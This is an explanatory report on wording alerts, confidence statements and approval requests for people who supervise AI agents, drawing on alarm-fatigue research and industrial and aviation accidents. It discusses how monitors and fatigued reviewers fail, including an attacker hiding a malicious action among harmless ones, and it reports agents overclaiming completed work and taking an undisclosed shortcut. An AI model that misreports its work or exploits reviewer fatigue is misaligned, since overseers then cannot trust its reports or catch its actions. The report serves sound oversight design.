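# Designing Alert Wording for Human Operators Who Oversee AI Agents

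## AI agents, their operators and the messages between them

An AI agent is software, built on a large language model, that carries out a task by using tools to take actions such as running commands, editing files, sending emails or entering payments. An operator is the person who supervises one or more agents and can approve, stop or correct what they do. Operators seldom watch every action, so they rely on short on-screen messages to learn what an agent has done, how likely a result is to be right, and when a person has to make a decision.

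Bad wording in these messages can lead operators to stop paying attention to them or to over-read them, which means taking a message to be broader or more certain than the evidence supports. Control rooms, cockpits, hospitals and web browsers have had both problems for decades, and most of what researchers know about alert wording comes from those settings. Experiments on AI agents' messages are few and recent.

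### What an agent does and what its operator sees

Ordinary software follows steps that a programmer fixed beforehand. Foster (2026) contrasts this with agents in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". A person states the goal in everyday language, the model turns it into a plan, and the software around the model carries out the plan with tools and revises it as results come back. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer that draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, point out that people who use agents hand over discretion as well as labour, meaning the judgment about which procedure to follow.

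A hypothetical but ordinary agent reconciles a company's supplier invoices. For each invoice, it finds the supplier in the company's records, looks up the purchase order and delivery note, compares quantities and prices, and enters the invoice for payment if everything matches. If something doesn't match, the agent might search old emails for an explanation, write to the supplier, or ask its operator, and nobody has specified in advance which of these it will do for a given invoice.

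Microsoft's *Supervise agent activities*, a manual page for the agents in its Business Central software, describes how an operator oversees an invoice agent. A red circle shows how many tasks need a person, and those tasks appear at the top of a list under the heading "Needs Attention". Each task has a timeline of the steps the agent has completed. The operator opens the step that needs attention, checks or corrects the content, and selects Confirm to let the agent continue. Selecting Stop ends the task permanently.

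Someone who runs many agents at once sees far less of each. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a screen called agent view in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code. Each agent gets one row with a name, a line of text and an age, and the rows are grouped under headings such as Needs input, Working and Completed.

The text on that screen comes from several sources. A designer wrote the headings, which are the same for every operator. While an agent works, its row shows its latest account of what it is doing, and when it is stuck, the row shows its question. At the end of each turn, a separate, smaller model writes a one-line summary. Other systems add a monitor, which is separate software that checks the agent's actions and raises alerts. An operator who reads "all tests pass" in an agent's row cannot tell from the words alone whether a program counted the test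 results or the agent merely asserted them.

A designer's control over a message also depends on who writes it. A designer can test a fixed sentence once and know that operators will see exactly that. A sentence composed by a model is different each time, and the designer can only steer it with instructions or a template. Fixed text can still be ambiguous. In Anthropic's agent view, the heading "Completed" covers sessions that finished, failed or were stopped by someone, and the operator has to look at the icon on the row to tell them apart.

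### Status reports, confidence statements and escalation flags

A status report is a message about what an agent has done, is doing or is waiting for. The invoice agent might post this one:

> March run: 212 of 214 invoices reconciled. 2 waiting for review.

If a line like this arrives every day, the operator will soon glance at it without reading the numbers. One month the total is 140 instead of 214 because a supplier's file failed to load, and nobody notices. Over-reading comes from the word "reconciled", which the operator takes to mean that the agent compared every line of every invoice with the order and the delivery note. The agent may have compared only the totals.

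A confidence statement gives, in words or numbers, the likelihood that a result or a warning is correct:

> Supplier identified as Northgate Paper Ltd (92% confident).

If almost every invoice carries a confidence figure between 90% and 95%, the figure doesn't help operators tell one invoice from another, and they learn to skip it. An operator who does read it may take 92% as the chance that the payment is correct, when it covers only the supplier's name. The figure may also be untested, so that nobody knows whether 92 out of 100 such matches turn out right. Microsoft uses an icon instead of a number, white for standard confidence and orange for low. Its operators can also open a short reason, such as "most frequently used value". That reason correctly states where the value came from, and a careful reader will see that it describes the supplier's past invoices and doesn't show whether this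 one is different.

An escalation flag passes a decision from the agent or the monitor to the operator:

> Invoice 4471 is £3,180 above its purchase order. Payment is on hold. Approve the higher amount or return the invoice to the supplier by 16:00.

The operator may approve the invoice without checking it closely because the last thirty flags of this sort were all freight surcharges. Or, although the flag indicates only a difference in price, the operator may take it as a sign of fraud or assume that the agent has checked everything else about the invoice and found it in order.

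An approval request is an escalation flag that asks the operator to allow or deny one specific action. Operators of coding agents see these messages more often than any other kind. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed the designs in use and found that most show a raw command on a single line, while some products ask only "Allow this action?" and give no context. Operators are unlikely to read too much into messages with so little in them, but they also have very little to base a decision on.

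### Habituation, alarm fatigue, compliance and reliance

Habituation is the weakening of attention to a repeated message. It can happen without false alarms. An operator can stop noticing the daily status report above even if it is accurate every time. Alarm fatigue is a slower or missing response after many alerts that needed no action. The operator has learned from experience that responding was usually a waste of time. The two often occur together but need different fixes. Varying the look of a message might reduce habituation, but it would do little for an operator who has good reason to expect the next flag to be pointless too.

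When the alerts are approval requests, the fatigue they cause is called approval fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats every request as using up some of the reviewer's attention and nudging the reviewer towards rubber-stamping, or approving without looking. On this view, a flag added "just to be safe" leaves less attention for all the others.

Compliance means acting when an alert sounds, and reliance means trusting that all is well when none does. The operator who opens invoice 4471 and looks into the difference is complying, and the one who leaves the 212 reconciled invoices alone is relying. The distinction matters because either can fail without the other. A run of false alarms, for instance, makes people slower to comply, but they may go on trusting every invoice that carries no flag.

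Operators over-rely on a monitor when they read too much into a lack of alerts. An empty list of flags may mean that the invoices are sound, but it may equally mean that the monitor has no rule for what went wrong. The operator sees no message in either case.

### Why attention is scarce

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the company's study of its own workforce, published in October, found that by August interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. The study calls human attention "the bottleneck" for what agents can produce.

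In an essay on the study, *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, Hochstein (2026) reports its estimates by department. A week of agent output would take one person 12 hours to read in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy work, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. The estimates assume a reading speed of 250 words a minute and 0.75 words for each token, the fragment of text that a language model produces at each step. At that speed, 424 hours of reading is about 6.4 million words per person per week. The invoice agent would belong to finance and accounting, where reading the output would take more than a 40-hour week, not counting the time needed to judge each item.

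These numbers call for some caution because Anthropic sells the agents and its staff use them more heavily than most people do. Operators also don't need to read every word an agent writes. But the problem does not depend on extreme use. Passi and Singh cite a test in which a team of five agents identified the two cities, among the birthplaces of American presidents, that lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words, or about 29 minutes of reading at the same speed.

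*‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a news report on the same study, reports that agents spent 80% of elapsed session time waiting for human input. The share of interactive sessions that employees devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. Waiting is not necessarily a loss, and Hochstein observes that the study never discusses whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. Waiting matters for alert wording mainly because the agents compete for the operator's attention. One engineer at the company compared them to children who call out with the same urgency whether they want a juice box opened or have cut a finger.

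Hochstein traces this to a request automation researchers made more than twenty years ago, that a machine working alongside people should have some model of what they are doing and what they believe. An agent without such a model cannot detect that its operator is already busy with a more serious problem. Until agents can, someone else has to rank their requests, and the wording has to show that ranking. Foster describes the underlying choice as an escalation policy, which weighs the disruption of interrupting a person against the risk of letting the agent act alone.

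### How agents differ from a plant or an aircraft

Before a chemical plant opens, its engineers can list most of the conditions that should trigger an alarm, such as an overheated vessel or a low tank, and write a text and name the response for each. Such a list is much harder to make for agents. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that because developers build agents to be flexible, nobody can list all the sequences of actions an agent might take or all the ways it might fail. A monitor will therefore sometimes have to describe a situation for which no one has prepared wording. The difference is one of degree, since Foster places systems on a scale from fixed procedures to open-ended generation of plans, and notes that a spacecraft program was already composing its own plans a quarter of a century ago.

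Plants and aircraft also have physical sensors, such as pressure gauges, that work independently of the control software. Gauges break, and crews have misread them, but they provide a separate source of information. The closest equivalent for an invoice agent is a set of records that other software keeps: the ledger, the bank's confirmation, and the log of each tool the agent used. An operator can use those records to confirm that a payment left the account, but not to determine whether the company owed the money.

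A correct result may not confirm that the work was sound. In the laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off, by averaging the speeds of each fly and then averaging across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted tolerance and the scientists at first counted the run as a success. They found the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

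The last difference, that the system under supervision may write the message about itself, matters most for wording. Unlike an altimeter, an agent writes an account of how its work is going. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) uses the term "false success" for a claim of completion that the actual state of the system contradicts.

There is good evidence that agents' accounts of their own work are often wrong. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files and compared each final report with a record of the files the agent had opened. In 67.9% of the runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report was misleading because it either claimed a full review or failed to mention the gap. The test was lenient, since reading a single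 line of a file counted as opening it, and the instructions did not encourage cheating. The study tested file review rather than invoice reconciliation, but a designer who lets the agent write "212 of 214 invoices reconciled" would do well to have other software check the count.

The human side has changed much less. Mitchell and colleagues begin from psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least ready to step in when it matters most. People's attention fades when watching an agent for much the same reasons as when watching an industrial plant, which is why findings from older fields are worth using. Those findings carry over best when they concern the person reading an alert, and poorly when they assume an independent sensor or a known list of faults.

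### What each kind of evidence can contribute

Designers can use theory to predict how people will respond to an alert, based on facts they may know beforehand, such as how often the alert will be wrong and how busy the operator is. Theory is little help in choosing between two particular sentences. A laboratory experiment is better for that, because researchers can change one word, keep everything else the same and randomly assign people to the two versions. But sessions are short, participants know they are being watched, and the dangerous event usually happens several times an hour, whereas an operator at work might meet it once a year.

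Accident reports describe events with real stakes, which experiments lack. Investigators can often establish which messages appeared, in what order, and how the crew interpreted them. However, they write with hindsight and seldom cover the many occasions when the same wording did no harm.

Data from systems in daily use cover many people over months, which is long enough for habits to form. Logs from coding tools, for example, record how often people approve a request, but not why. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. The log shows the same click in every case. Interviews can help explain why people approve requests, but people's memories of their own inattention are a weak guide to how often it happens, so both sources are needed.

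## Theory: how false alarms and workload shape the response to an alert

Before writing the text of an alert, a designer can use three numbers to estimate how often the alert will be right: the share of dangerous events the monitor catches, the share of harmless events it flags by mistake, and how common dangerous events are. For AI agents, the last number is likely to matter most, because the great majority of a working agent's actions are harmless.

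### How often an alert is right

Signal detection theory is the standard mathematical description of how a person or a machine distinguishes signals from noise. For example, a monitor might give each agent action a risk score. Dangerous actions tend to score higher, but the scores overlap, because a routine clean-up of temporary files can look much like the deletion of someone's work. The monitor raises an alert whenever a score exceeds its decision threshold. The hit rate is the share of dangerous actions that trigger an alert, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that do.

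Moving the threshold moves both rates in the same direction. A lower threshold catches more dangerous actions and also flags more harmless ones. To catch more without flagging more, the monitor needs better sensitivity, which means a wider gap between the scores of dangerous and harmless actions. If the scores in each group form bell curves of equal width, sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

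> d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A good monitor, with a 90% hit rate and a 2% false alarm rate, has a d′ of 1.28 + 2.05, or about 3.3. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, used an alarm with a d′ of only 1.09 in their experiments.

Operators don't see any of these rates directly. They learn from experience how often an alert turns out to be true, which is its positive predictive value. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and 10 of them are dangerous. The monitor catches 9 of the 10. It also flags 2% of the 9,990 harmless actions, or about 200. The operator therefore gets about 209 alerts, of which 9 are true, and the positive predictive value is 4.3%, or one alert in 23. Bayes' rule gives the same result for any monitor:

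> positive predictive value = (H × p) / (H × p + F × (1 − p))

H is the hit rate, F is the false alarm rate, and p is the base rate, the share of all actions that are dangerous. A perfect hit rate would raise the share of alerts that are correct to only 4.8%, because the 200 false alerts would remain. If dangerous actions were ten times as common, 31% of the same monitor's alerts would be correct.

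*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) argues that collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of warnings will precede one, even when the detector is sensitive and seldom raises a false alarm. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) adds that very strict thresholds do not remove the problem. Figures from working systems fit the theory. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a survey in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and judged 83% of them false. For hospitals, it cites a range of 85% to 99.4% for the share of alarms that are invalid.

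Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% helps a great deal, but the cost depends on how the designer does it.

| Monitor | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Alerts a day | True alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 2% | 209 | 9 | 4.3% |
| Higher threshold, same sensitivity | 60% | 0.1% | 16 | 6 | 37% |
| Better sensitivity | 90% | 0.1% | 19 | 9 | 47% |

With better sensitivity, nearly half the alerts are true and the monitor still catches nine dangerous actions. Raising the threshold on the existing monitor gives the operator a similar improvement, but the number of dangerous actions that pass without an alert rises from one to four a day.

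### How people respond to alerts that are often false

In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001), students monitored a simulated production process with the help of a warning indicator. They partly adjusted to how informative the indicator was, but kept responding to worthless warnings until the end of the experiment. Worthless warnings were especially hard to ignore when the indicator was part of the display the students were judging. The results pointed to a distinction between compliance and reliance, which Meyer later set out in full in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*.

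In theory, compliance should follow the positive predictive value, and reliance should follow the negative predictive value, which is the chance that an event without an alert is harmless. For the original monitor above, that chance is 99.99%, since only one of the 9,791 unflagged actions is dangerous. An operator using this monitor has good reason to trust that an unflagged action is harmless and to doubt any given alert.

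It can be rational to check an alert even when it is probably false. Checking is worthwhile when the positive predictive value multiplied by the loss that a check would prevent is greater than the loss from checking. At a positive predictive value of 4.3%, the loss prevented has to be at least 23 times the loss from checking. *Oversight Has a Capacity* sets the loss from letting through the worst actions at 50 times the loss from a needless interruption. On those figures, the average loss is 2.2 units from ignoring an alert and one unit from checking it, so the operator should check every alert, although 22 in 23 will be false.

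People don't follow this rule closely. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), 138 undergraduates worked on a demanding task while alarms sounded, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, which is called probability matching. The rest answered all of the alarms or none. Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell which alarms are true. If 25% are true, ignoring every alarm gives the right response 75% of the time, while answering a random quarter of them gives it 62.5%. If missing a true alarm would be very harmful, answering every alarm is better than either.

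Manzey and his colleagues found that a group's average response rate can be close to the share of alarms that are true even when few individuals respond at that rate. In their first experiment, 56 students ordered supplies for a simulated chemical plant and also decided whether to rework containers that an alarm had flagged. They had no way to check the alarm. When 10% of alarms were true, students answered about 16% of all alarms in the second half of the session. But among the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than nine alarms in ten, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered practically all. A team of operators with a moderate response rate may include several people who have stopped responding.

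The effect of false alarms on reliance is less settled. Manzey and colleagues found that false alarms reduced compliance but not reliance, as Meyer's theory predicts, but they cite other experiments in which false alarms reduced both. A designer therefore shouldn't assume that an operator who has stopped acting on alerts still interprets the absence of an alert correctly.

Some evidence also favors tolerating false alarms. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots do a tracking task, as a stand-in for flying, while an imperfect alert helped them watch for conflicting traffic. In one experiment the alert produced as many misses as false alarms, and in the other it produced four false alarms for every miss. With more false alarms, the pilots complied less, yet they detected conflicts more accurately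 and tracked better. However, more than half of the aircraft in that second experiment were real conflicts, so about 72% of the two-level alerts were true. The result supports a low alert threshold when danger is common, but a designer can learn little from it about alerts that are right 4% of the time.

### What changes when operators can check

Most operators of agents can open a log or a file to investigate an alert before deciding what to do. In the second experiment by Manzey and his colleagues, 80 new participants could open the raw data behind each alarm. A check took about eight seconds and always gave the right answer. Participants almost never ignored alarms. Even when only 10% of alarms were true, they checked most of them and made the right decision 98% of the time. But checking reduced how much other work they did. In groups whose alarms were true half the time or less, participants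 completed about 61 supply orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

Lengthening the check to about 14 seconds, in the third experiment, made participants check only slightly less often. Adding another task, in the fourth experiment, had a larger effect. Three of the 12 people whose alarms were true 10% of the time now ignored more than nine in ten alarms. Busier participants also checked all-clear signals less often. In the condition where 93% of these signals were correct, they checked about 9% of them, compared with about 40% among the less busy participants in the second experiment.

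An operator with a queue of agents waiting for answers works in conditions closer to those of the fourth experiment than the second. The number of checks also adds to the workload. At eight seconds each, 209 checks take 28 minutes. If each check means reading a log for two minutes, they take seven hours, and the operator can't do them all however the alerts are worded.

### Why people miss rare dangers

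A check is only useful if the operator recognises the danger when they see it, and people are worse at recognising things they rarely see. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues first measured it in 2005 by asking people to search images for a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that people in that study missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half the images, and 30% when they appeared in 1%.

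The usual explanation of the low-prevalence effect, summarised in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026), is that people who rarely find a target demand stronger evidence before they report one and give up sooner when nothing stands out. Early quitting cannot fully explain the effect, because it also occurs when people watch a continuously changing display, where there is no separate search to abandon. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) attributes the effect there to the strength of evidence an item needs before it triggers a response. Watching a stream of agent activity is more like this task than like searching one picture after another.

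People are even more likely to miss targets that are rarer still. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from a game. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. In the example above, dangerous actions make up 0.1% of the total, which is below the 0.15% threshold.

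These numbers come from experiments with pictures, so we shouldn't expect the same percentages from people reading commands or invoices. But the direction of the effect is a reason to use a monitor. An operator who reads the whole log is looking for one dangerous action in a thousand, while in the alert queue one in 23 is dangerous. Lowering the false alarm rate to 0.1% while keeping the same hit rate would raise that to almost one in two. Fewer false alarms therefore save the operator time and make dangerous actions easier to recognise.

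*Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people speed up when targets are rare, and that many misses are hasty responses that they can correct if given the chance. A short delay between an operator's click on "Approve" and the action would give the operator that chance, but only if they are still thinking about the request.

### A model of a reviewer who tires

Most of the calculations so far treat the two-hundredth alert of the day like the first. *Oversight Has a Capacity* drops that assumption. In its model, a guard scores each proposed action and either lets it run or escalates it to a human reviewer. The reviewer makes no mistakes for the first C reviews. Every review after that takes two percentage points off the reviewer's reliability, down to a floor of 20%:

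> r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here, ℓ is the number of reviews so far. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 would catch 60% of dangerous actions around the 45th review and 20% from the 65th onwards.

A guard that escalates too few actions lets dangerous ones through itself, while one that escalates too many tires the reviewer, who then approves dangerous actions. Safety is therefore highest at an intermediate escalation rate. With a capacity of 25, escalating everything let 57% of dangerous actions through, and escalating 64% of actions let 42% through. With a capacity of 50, the best escalation rate was 72%, which let 22% of dangerous actions through, compared with 39% when everything was escalated.

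The study modelled the reviewer with a formula and had no human participants. Fixed rules and a language model produced the risk scores for 125 coding actions, which one author had labelled by hand. As the paper acknowledges, the peak follows from the assumption that reliability falls as reviews accumulate, and nobody has fitted the curve to real reviewers. The formula has no term for rest, and it treats a fresh reviewer as perfect, which is optimistic. The actions were also deliberately hard, and 83 of the 125 either needed approval or deserved a block. The 64% escalation rate therefore can't be used to estimate the rate in an ordinary stream in which one action in a thousand is dangerous.

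The formula is more useful for comparing the monitors in the table. If a reviewer has a capacity of 25 alerts and the true alerts are spread evenly through the day, the reviewer catches about three of the nine true alerts among the 209 from the lower-threshold monitor. The higher-threshold monitor sends only 16 alerts, which the reviewer can handle, and the reviewer catches all six true ones. The higher-threshold monitor therefore misses more dangerous actions but leads to about twice as many being stopped. The exact figures depend on an invented fatigue curve, but the higher threshold will lead to more stopped actions whenever fatigue makes the reviewer miss more true alerts than the lower threshold adds.

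An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. In the simulation, the attacker had a 40% chance of success after 50 harmless actions when the guard escalated 88% of routine actions. When the guard escalated 26%, the chance stayed at zero until about 100 harmless actions, then rose.

Conklin and colleagues propose adjusting escalation to the operator's workload from moment to moment. On a submarine, for example, software would estimate how busy the crew is from the boat's depth, manoeuvres and nearby vessels, and would hold back low-value alerts at busy times. They say their central hypothesis, that such data predict how well people review alerts, still needs testing. Because operators may grow complacent when software hides alerts, the proposal also requires a log of everything hidden and regular forced reviews.

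### Where wording can act

The psychologist Michael Wogalter and his colleagues describe a person's response to a warning as a series of stages: attention, comprehension, belief, motivation and behaviour. A failure at one stage can stop the process before it reaches the next. Consider two alerts about the same payment by the invoice agent:

> WARNING: Risky payment detected. Review required.

> £48,200 to Northgate Paper Ltd is going to a bank account added today. Call the supplier on the number in the ledger before approving.

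Wording has the least influence on attention, because an operator has to look at an alert before reading it. It can still affect whether an operator who glances at an alert goes on to read it. The first alert looks the same every time, while the second opens with details that change from case to case. Wording has much more influence on comprehension. "Risky" could mean fraud, a duplicate or a large amount, and the second alert makes clear which one it is.

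At the belief stage, operators weigh the alert's text against their past experience. Someone who has seen 22 false alerts for every true one will doubt the word "risky", but can confirm in the ledger that the account is new. Motivation depends on whether a check seems worth the trouble, and the second alert lets the operator compare the £48,200 at stake with the effort of a phone call. It also states which action to take, which helps at the behaviour stage.

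Some alerts need less text. Smith, in *On-product Warnings as Reminders*, notes Wogalter and Laughery's suggestion that a warning can also work by reminding readers of something they already know. For an accounts clerk trained to spot payment fraud, "new bank account" may be enough.

### Whether wording can rescue an alert that is nearly always false

When so few alerts are true, a fixed sentence can do little to help, however it is worded. The same words appear on the 9 true alerts and the 200 false ones, so the operator can't use them to tell which are true. A more alarming sentence might get operators to check more of the 209 for a while, but they would keep learning that most checks find nothing. That can lead them to ignore alerts. In the first experiment by Manzey and his colleagues, people who had no means of checking left most alarms unanswered when 10% were true.

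The claim fails when the alert text includes evidence that differs between true and false alerts. Suppose a line about the bank account lets the operator dismiss nine in ten of the false alerts at a glance while keeping all the true ones. About 29 alerts remain, 9 of them true, so 31% of the alerts that need real work are true. The monitor is no more accurate than before, but the operator can now do a quick second round of sorting, which the fixed sentence did not allow. The option to check worked this way in the second experiment, where the alarm was just as unreliable but people seldom ignored it.

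*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested added information more directly, in an experiment on forecasts. Participants decided whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a decision aid that was often wrong. Slightly lowering the aid's false alarm rate had no significant effect on how far people followed the advice or how good their decisions were. Adding a probability to the forecast improved both. Alarms graded by likelihood also tell people how likely the event is. But the aid was far more reliable than an alert that is right once in 23 times, since at least three in ten of its recommendations to salt were followed by a freeze.

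None of these experiments tested alerts as unreliable as that, and the checks in Manzey's laboratory were always correct. An agent's explanation of its own action can be wrong, so evidence in an alert is most useful when it comes from a separate record such as the ledger. When an alert has no such evidence, Manzey and colleagues recommend a binding rule instead of leaving the choice to the operator. Where a miss would be serious, they say people should respond to every alarm, as airline crews do with collision-avoidance alerts. If more than half the alarms are true, they suggest automating the response, since people would respond to nearly all of them anyway. For an agent, that could mean blocking the action without asking the operator.

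Better wording also doesn't give operators more time to read alerts. With 209 alerts a day, a designer will usually gain more by first removing false ones, through better detection or a higher threshold, and then adding the evidence for each remaining alert to its text.

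## Accident reports and the alarm rules written after them

An operator can take an accurate, timely alert seriously and still do the wrong thing because they misunderstand the message. Accident reports show how this happens, but not how often other operators responded correctly to the same message. Aviation provides some evidence on both, because airlines and air traffic services also record how pilots respond to alerts on ordinary flights.

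### Three Mile Island: a light that showed a command

On 28 March 1979, pressure rose in the cooling system of a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and a relief valve opened to release it. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which reported that October, a light in the control room showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve. The operators took it to mean that the valve had closed and did not heed other signs that it was still open. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours.

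The light accurately showed the command, but the operators took it to show the valve's actual position. The mistake also affected how they read their other instruments. They worried that the system was filling with water, so they cut the emergency cooling flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the reactor core was uncovered for long periods and suffered severe damage.

A light that showed the valve's real position would have removed one of several causes, and it is hard to say how much of the damage it would have prevented. The Commission concluded that even with the valve stuck open, the core would have survived if the operators had not interfered with the emergency cooling. It also blamed poor training and inadequate procedures. Eighteen months before the accident, a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, another plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer,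 and operators there had also interfered with the emergency cooling. That plant was running at only 9% power, and someone closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer warned in a memo that the same event at full power could uncover the core, but neither the manufacturer nor the regulator alerted other plants.

The operators also had too many alarms. More than 100 went off early in the accident, and the control room had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that listed them ran more than an hour behind and jammed at one point. The firm that designed the plant had recognised the danger of too many alarms but had not resolved it. A shift supervisor testified that the panel had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit.

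An AI agent can easily produce the equivalent of the valve light. When it calls a payment tool and gets no error back, it may post the first of these two status reports:

> Payment of £48,200 sent to Northgate Paper Ltd.

> Payment instruction for £48,200 submitted to the bank at 14:02. No confirmation from the bank yet.

An operator is likely to read "sent" to mean the money has left the account, although the agent has evidence only that the tool accepted the instruction. The second report separates the command from its result and identifies the evidence still missing. The accident supports this distinction as a precaution, but it can't show how many operators would misread the first version.

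### Milford Haven: 275 alarms in 11 minutes

The explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 followed several hours of disturbance that began with an electrical storm. As at Three Mile Island, a valve's indicated position was wrong. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a case summary by the UK Health and Safety Executive, notes that a control valve was shut when the control system indicated that it was open. Liquid built up, overfilled a vessel in the flare system and broke a pipe, and the escaping hydrocarbons exploded.

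HSE's full investigation report, published in 1997, made the case a standard example of an alarm flood. In the 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. At 250 words a minute, a person can read about ten words in that time. Even if the operators had split the alarms evenly, each would have had less than five seconds to read an alarm, work out what it meant and respond.

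The alarm priorities gave operators little help in choosing which alarms to act on. Of the 2,040 alarms in the system, 87% had high priority, although many were there only for information. Even if every alarm that needed urgent action had been in the high-priority group, a high-priority alarm would have been only 1.15 times as likely to be urgent as an alarm picked at random (1 ÷ 0.87). If only 5% had been given high priority, it would have been 20 times as likely (1 ÷ 0.05). A priority label becomes less useful as designers apply it to more messages, however strong its wording.

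The HSE summary also lists as causes control panel graphics that gave no overview of the process and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. Each alarm described one small part of the plant, so the operators had to work out the state of the whole plant themselves while more alarms arrived.

Agents can produce floods of the same kind. If one supplier's file fails to load, an invoice agent might raise a separate flag for each of the 74 invoices it can't match. A monitor that recognises the common cause can send one alert instead:

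> Northgate Paper's order file failed to load at 06:10. 74 invoices are on hold. Reload the file or contact the supplier.

In its summary of the accident, IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, draws two lessons about alarms. Each alarm should have a documented operator response, and the total number of alarms should not exceed what the control board operator can monitor effectively. Both are reasonable conclusions from a single accident, but neither includes a number.

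### "Adjust vertical speed, adjust"

The collision-avoidance system TCAS has the best record of what happens when designers reword an alert. TCAS tracks nearby aircraft and, if one comes too close, gives the pilots a spoken instruction called a resolution advisory, while a cockpit display marks in green the vertical speeds they should fly. "Climb, climb" and "Descend, descend" need little explanation. The difficult advisories were for an aircraft that could keep climbing or descending, but only more slowly.

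An early version of TCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, used the alerts "Reduce climb, reduce climb" and "Reduce descent, reduce descent". Some pilots climbed or descended faster instead. Arino, Vallauri and colleagues (2007) report in *CP115 (LOLO) Evaluation Report*, a study for the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, that crews sometimes seemed to have missed the word "reduce" and heard an instruction to climb or descend.

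An on-screen list of agents can cause the same error by cutting off the end of a line. "Payment to Northgate sent to wrong account" might appear as "Payment to Northgate sent". Putting the problem first ("Wrong account: payment to Northgate") protects against this.

The next version, which became mandatory in Europe in 2000, replaced both phrases with "Adjust vertical speed, adjust". The new wording could no longer be mistaken for "climb", but it didn't give a direction. Pilots had to read the direction from the display, and some still went the wrong way. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, reports that monitoring found as many as 23 incorrect responses a year.

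Arino and colleagues describe an incident from March 2003 in which an Airbus A320 was climbing at 3,000 feet per minute towards a level 1,000 feet below another aircraft. TCAS told the pilot to limit the climb to 1,000 feet per minute, but the pilot increased it to more than 7,000. The two aircraft passed 300 feet apart vertically and 0.8 nautical miles apart horizontally. In February 2005, another A320 pilot made the same mistake and reached the same altitude as the other aircraft, 1.6 nautical miles away.

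### How much of the error came from the words

The spoken phrase covered four advisories, which limited vertical speed to 0, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 feet per minute. A major European airline compared pilots' responses to them on its A320 fleet. Fewer than 1% of responses to the zero limit were in the wrong direction, compared with 4% to 7% for the other three. The phrase was the same for all four, so the wording alone can't explain the difference.

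The display probably explains the errors. A pilot who has to climb more slowly must push the control stick forward. For most advisories that call for a push, the green area was in the negative range of vertical speeds. With a limit of 2,000 feet per minute, it extended into the positive range, where pilots were used to seeing it when they had to pull up. Arino and colleagues found that some pilots followed the position of the green area. They regard the design of the advisory, including this display, as the main cause of the errors, and say the vague phrase and a lack of training contributed.

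Airlines improved their training programmes and ran information campaigns about this specific error, but it kept happening. The pilots involved often believed they had followed the advisory correctly, so a designer is unlikely to find this sort of error by asking people whether a message is clear.

Arino and colleagues also estimated the danger. They counted 15 wrong-way responses in which aircraft overshot their assigned altitude in French airspace during 2004 and 2005, over 3.93 million flight hours. That is 3.82 per million hours. They then estimated the chance that such an event would end in a collision:

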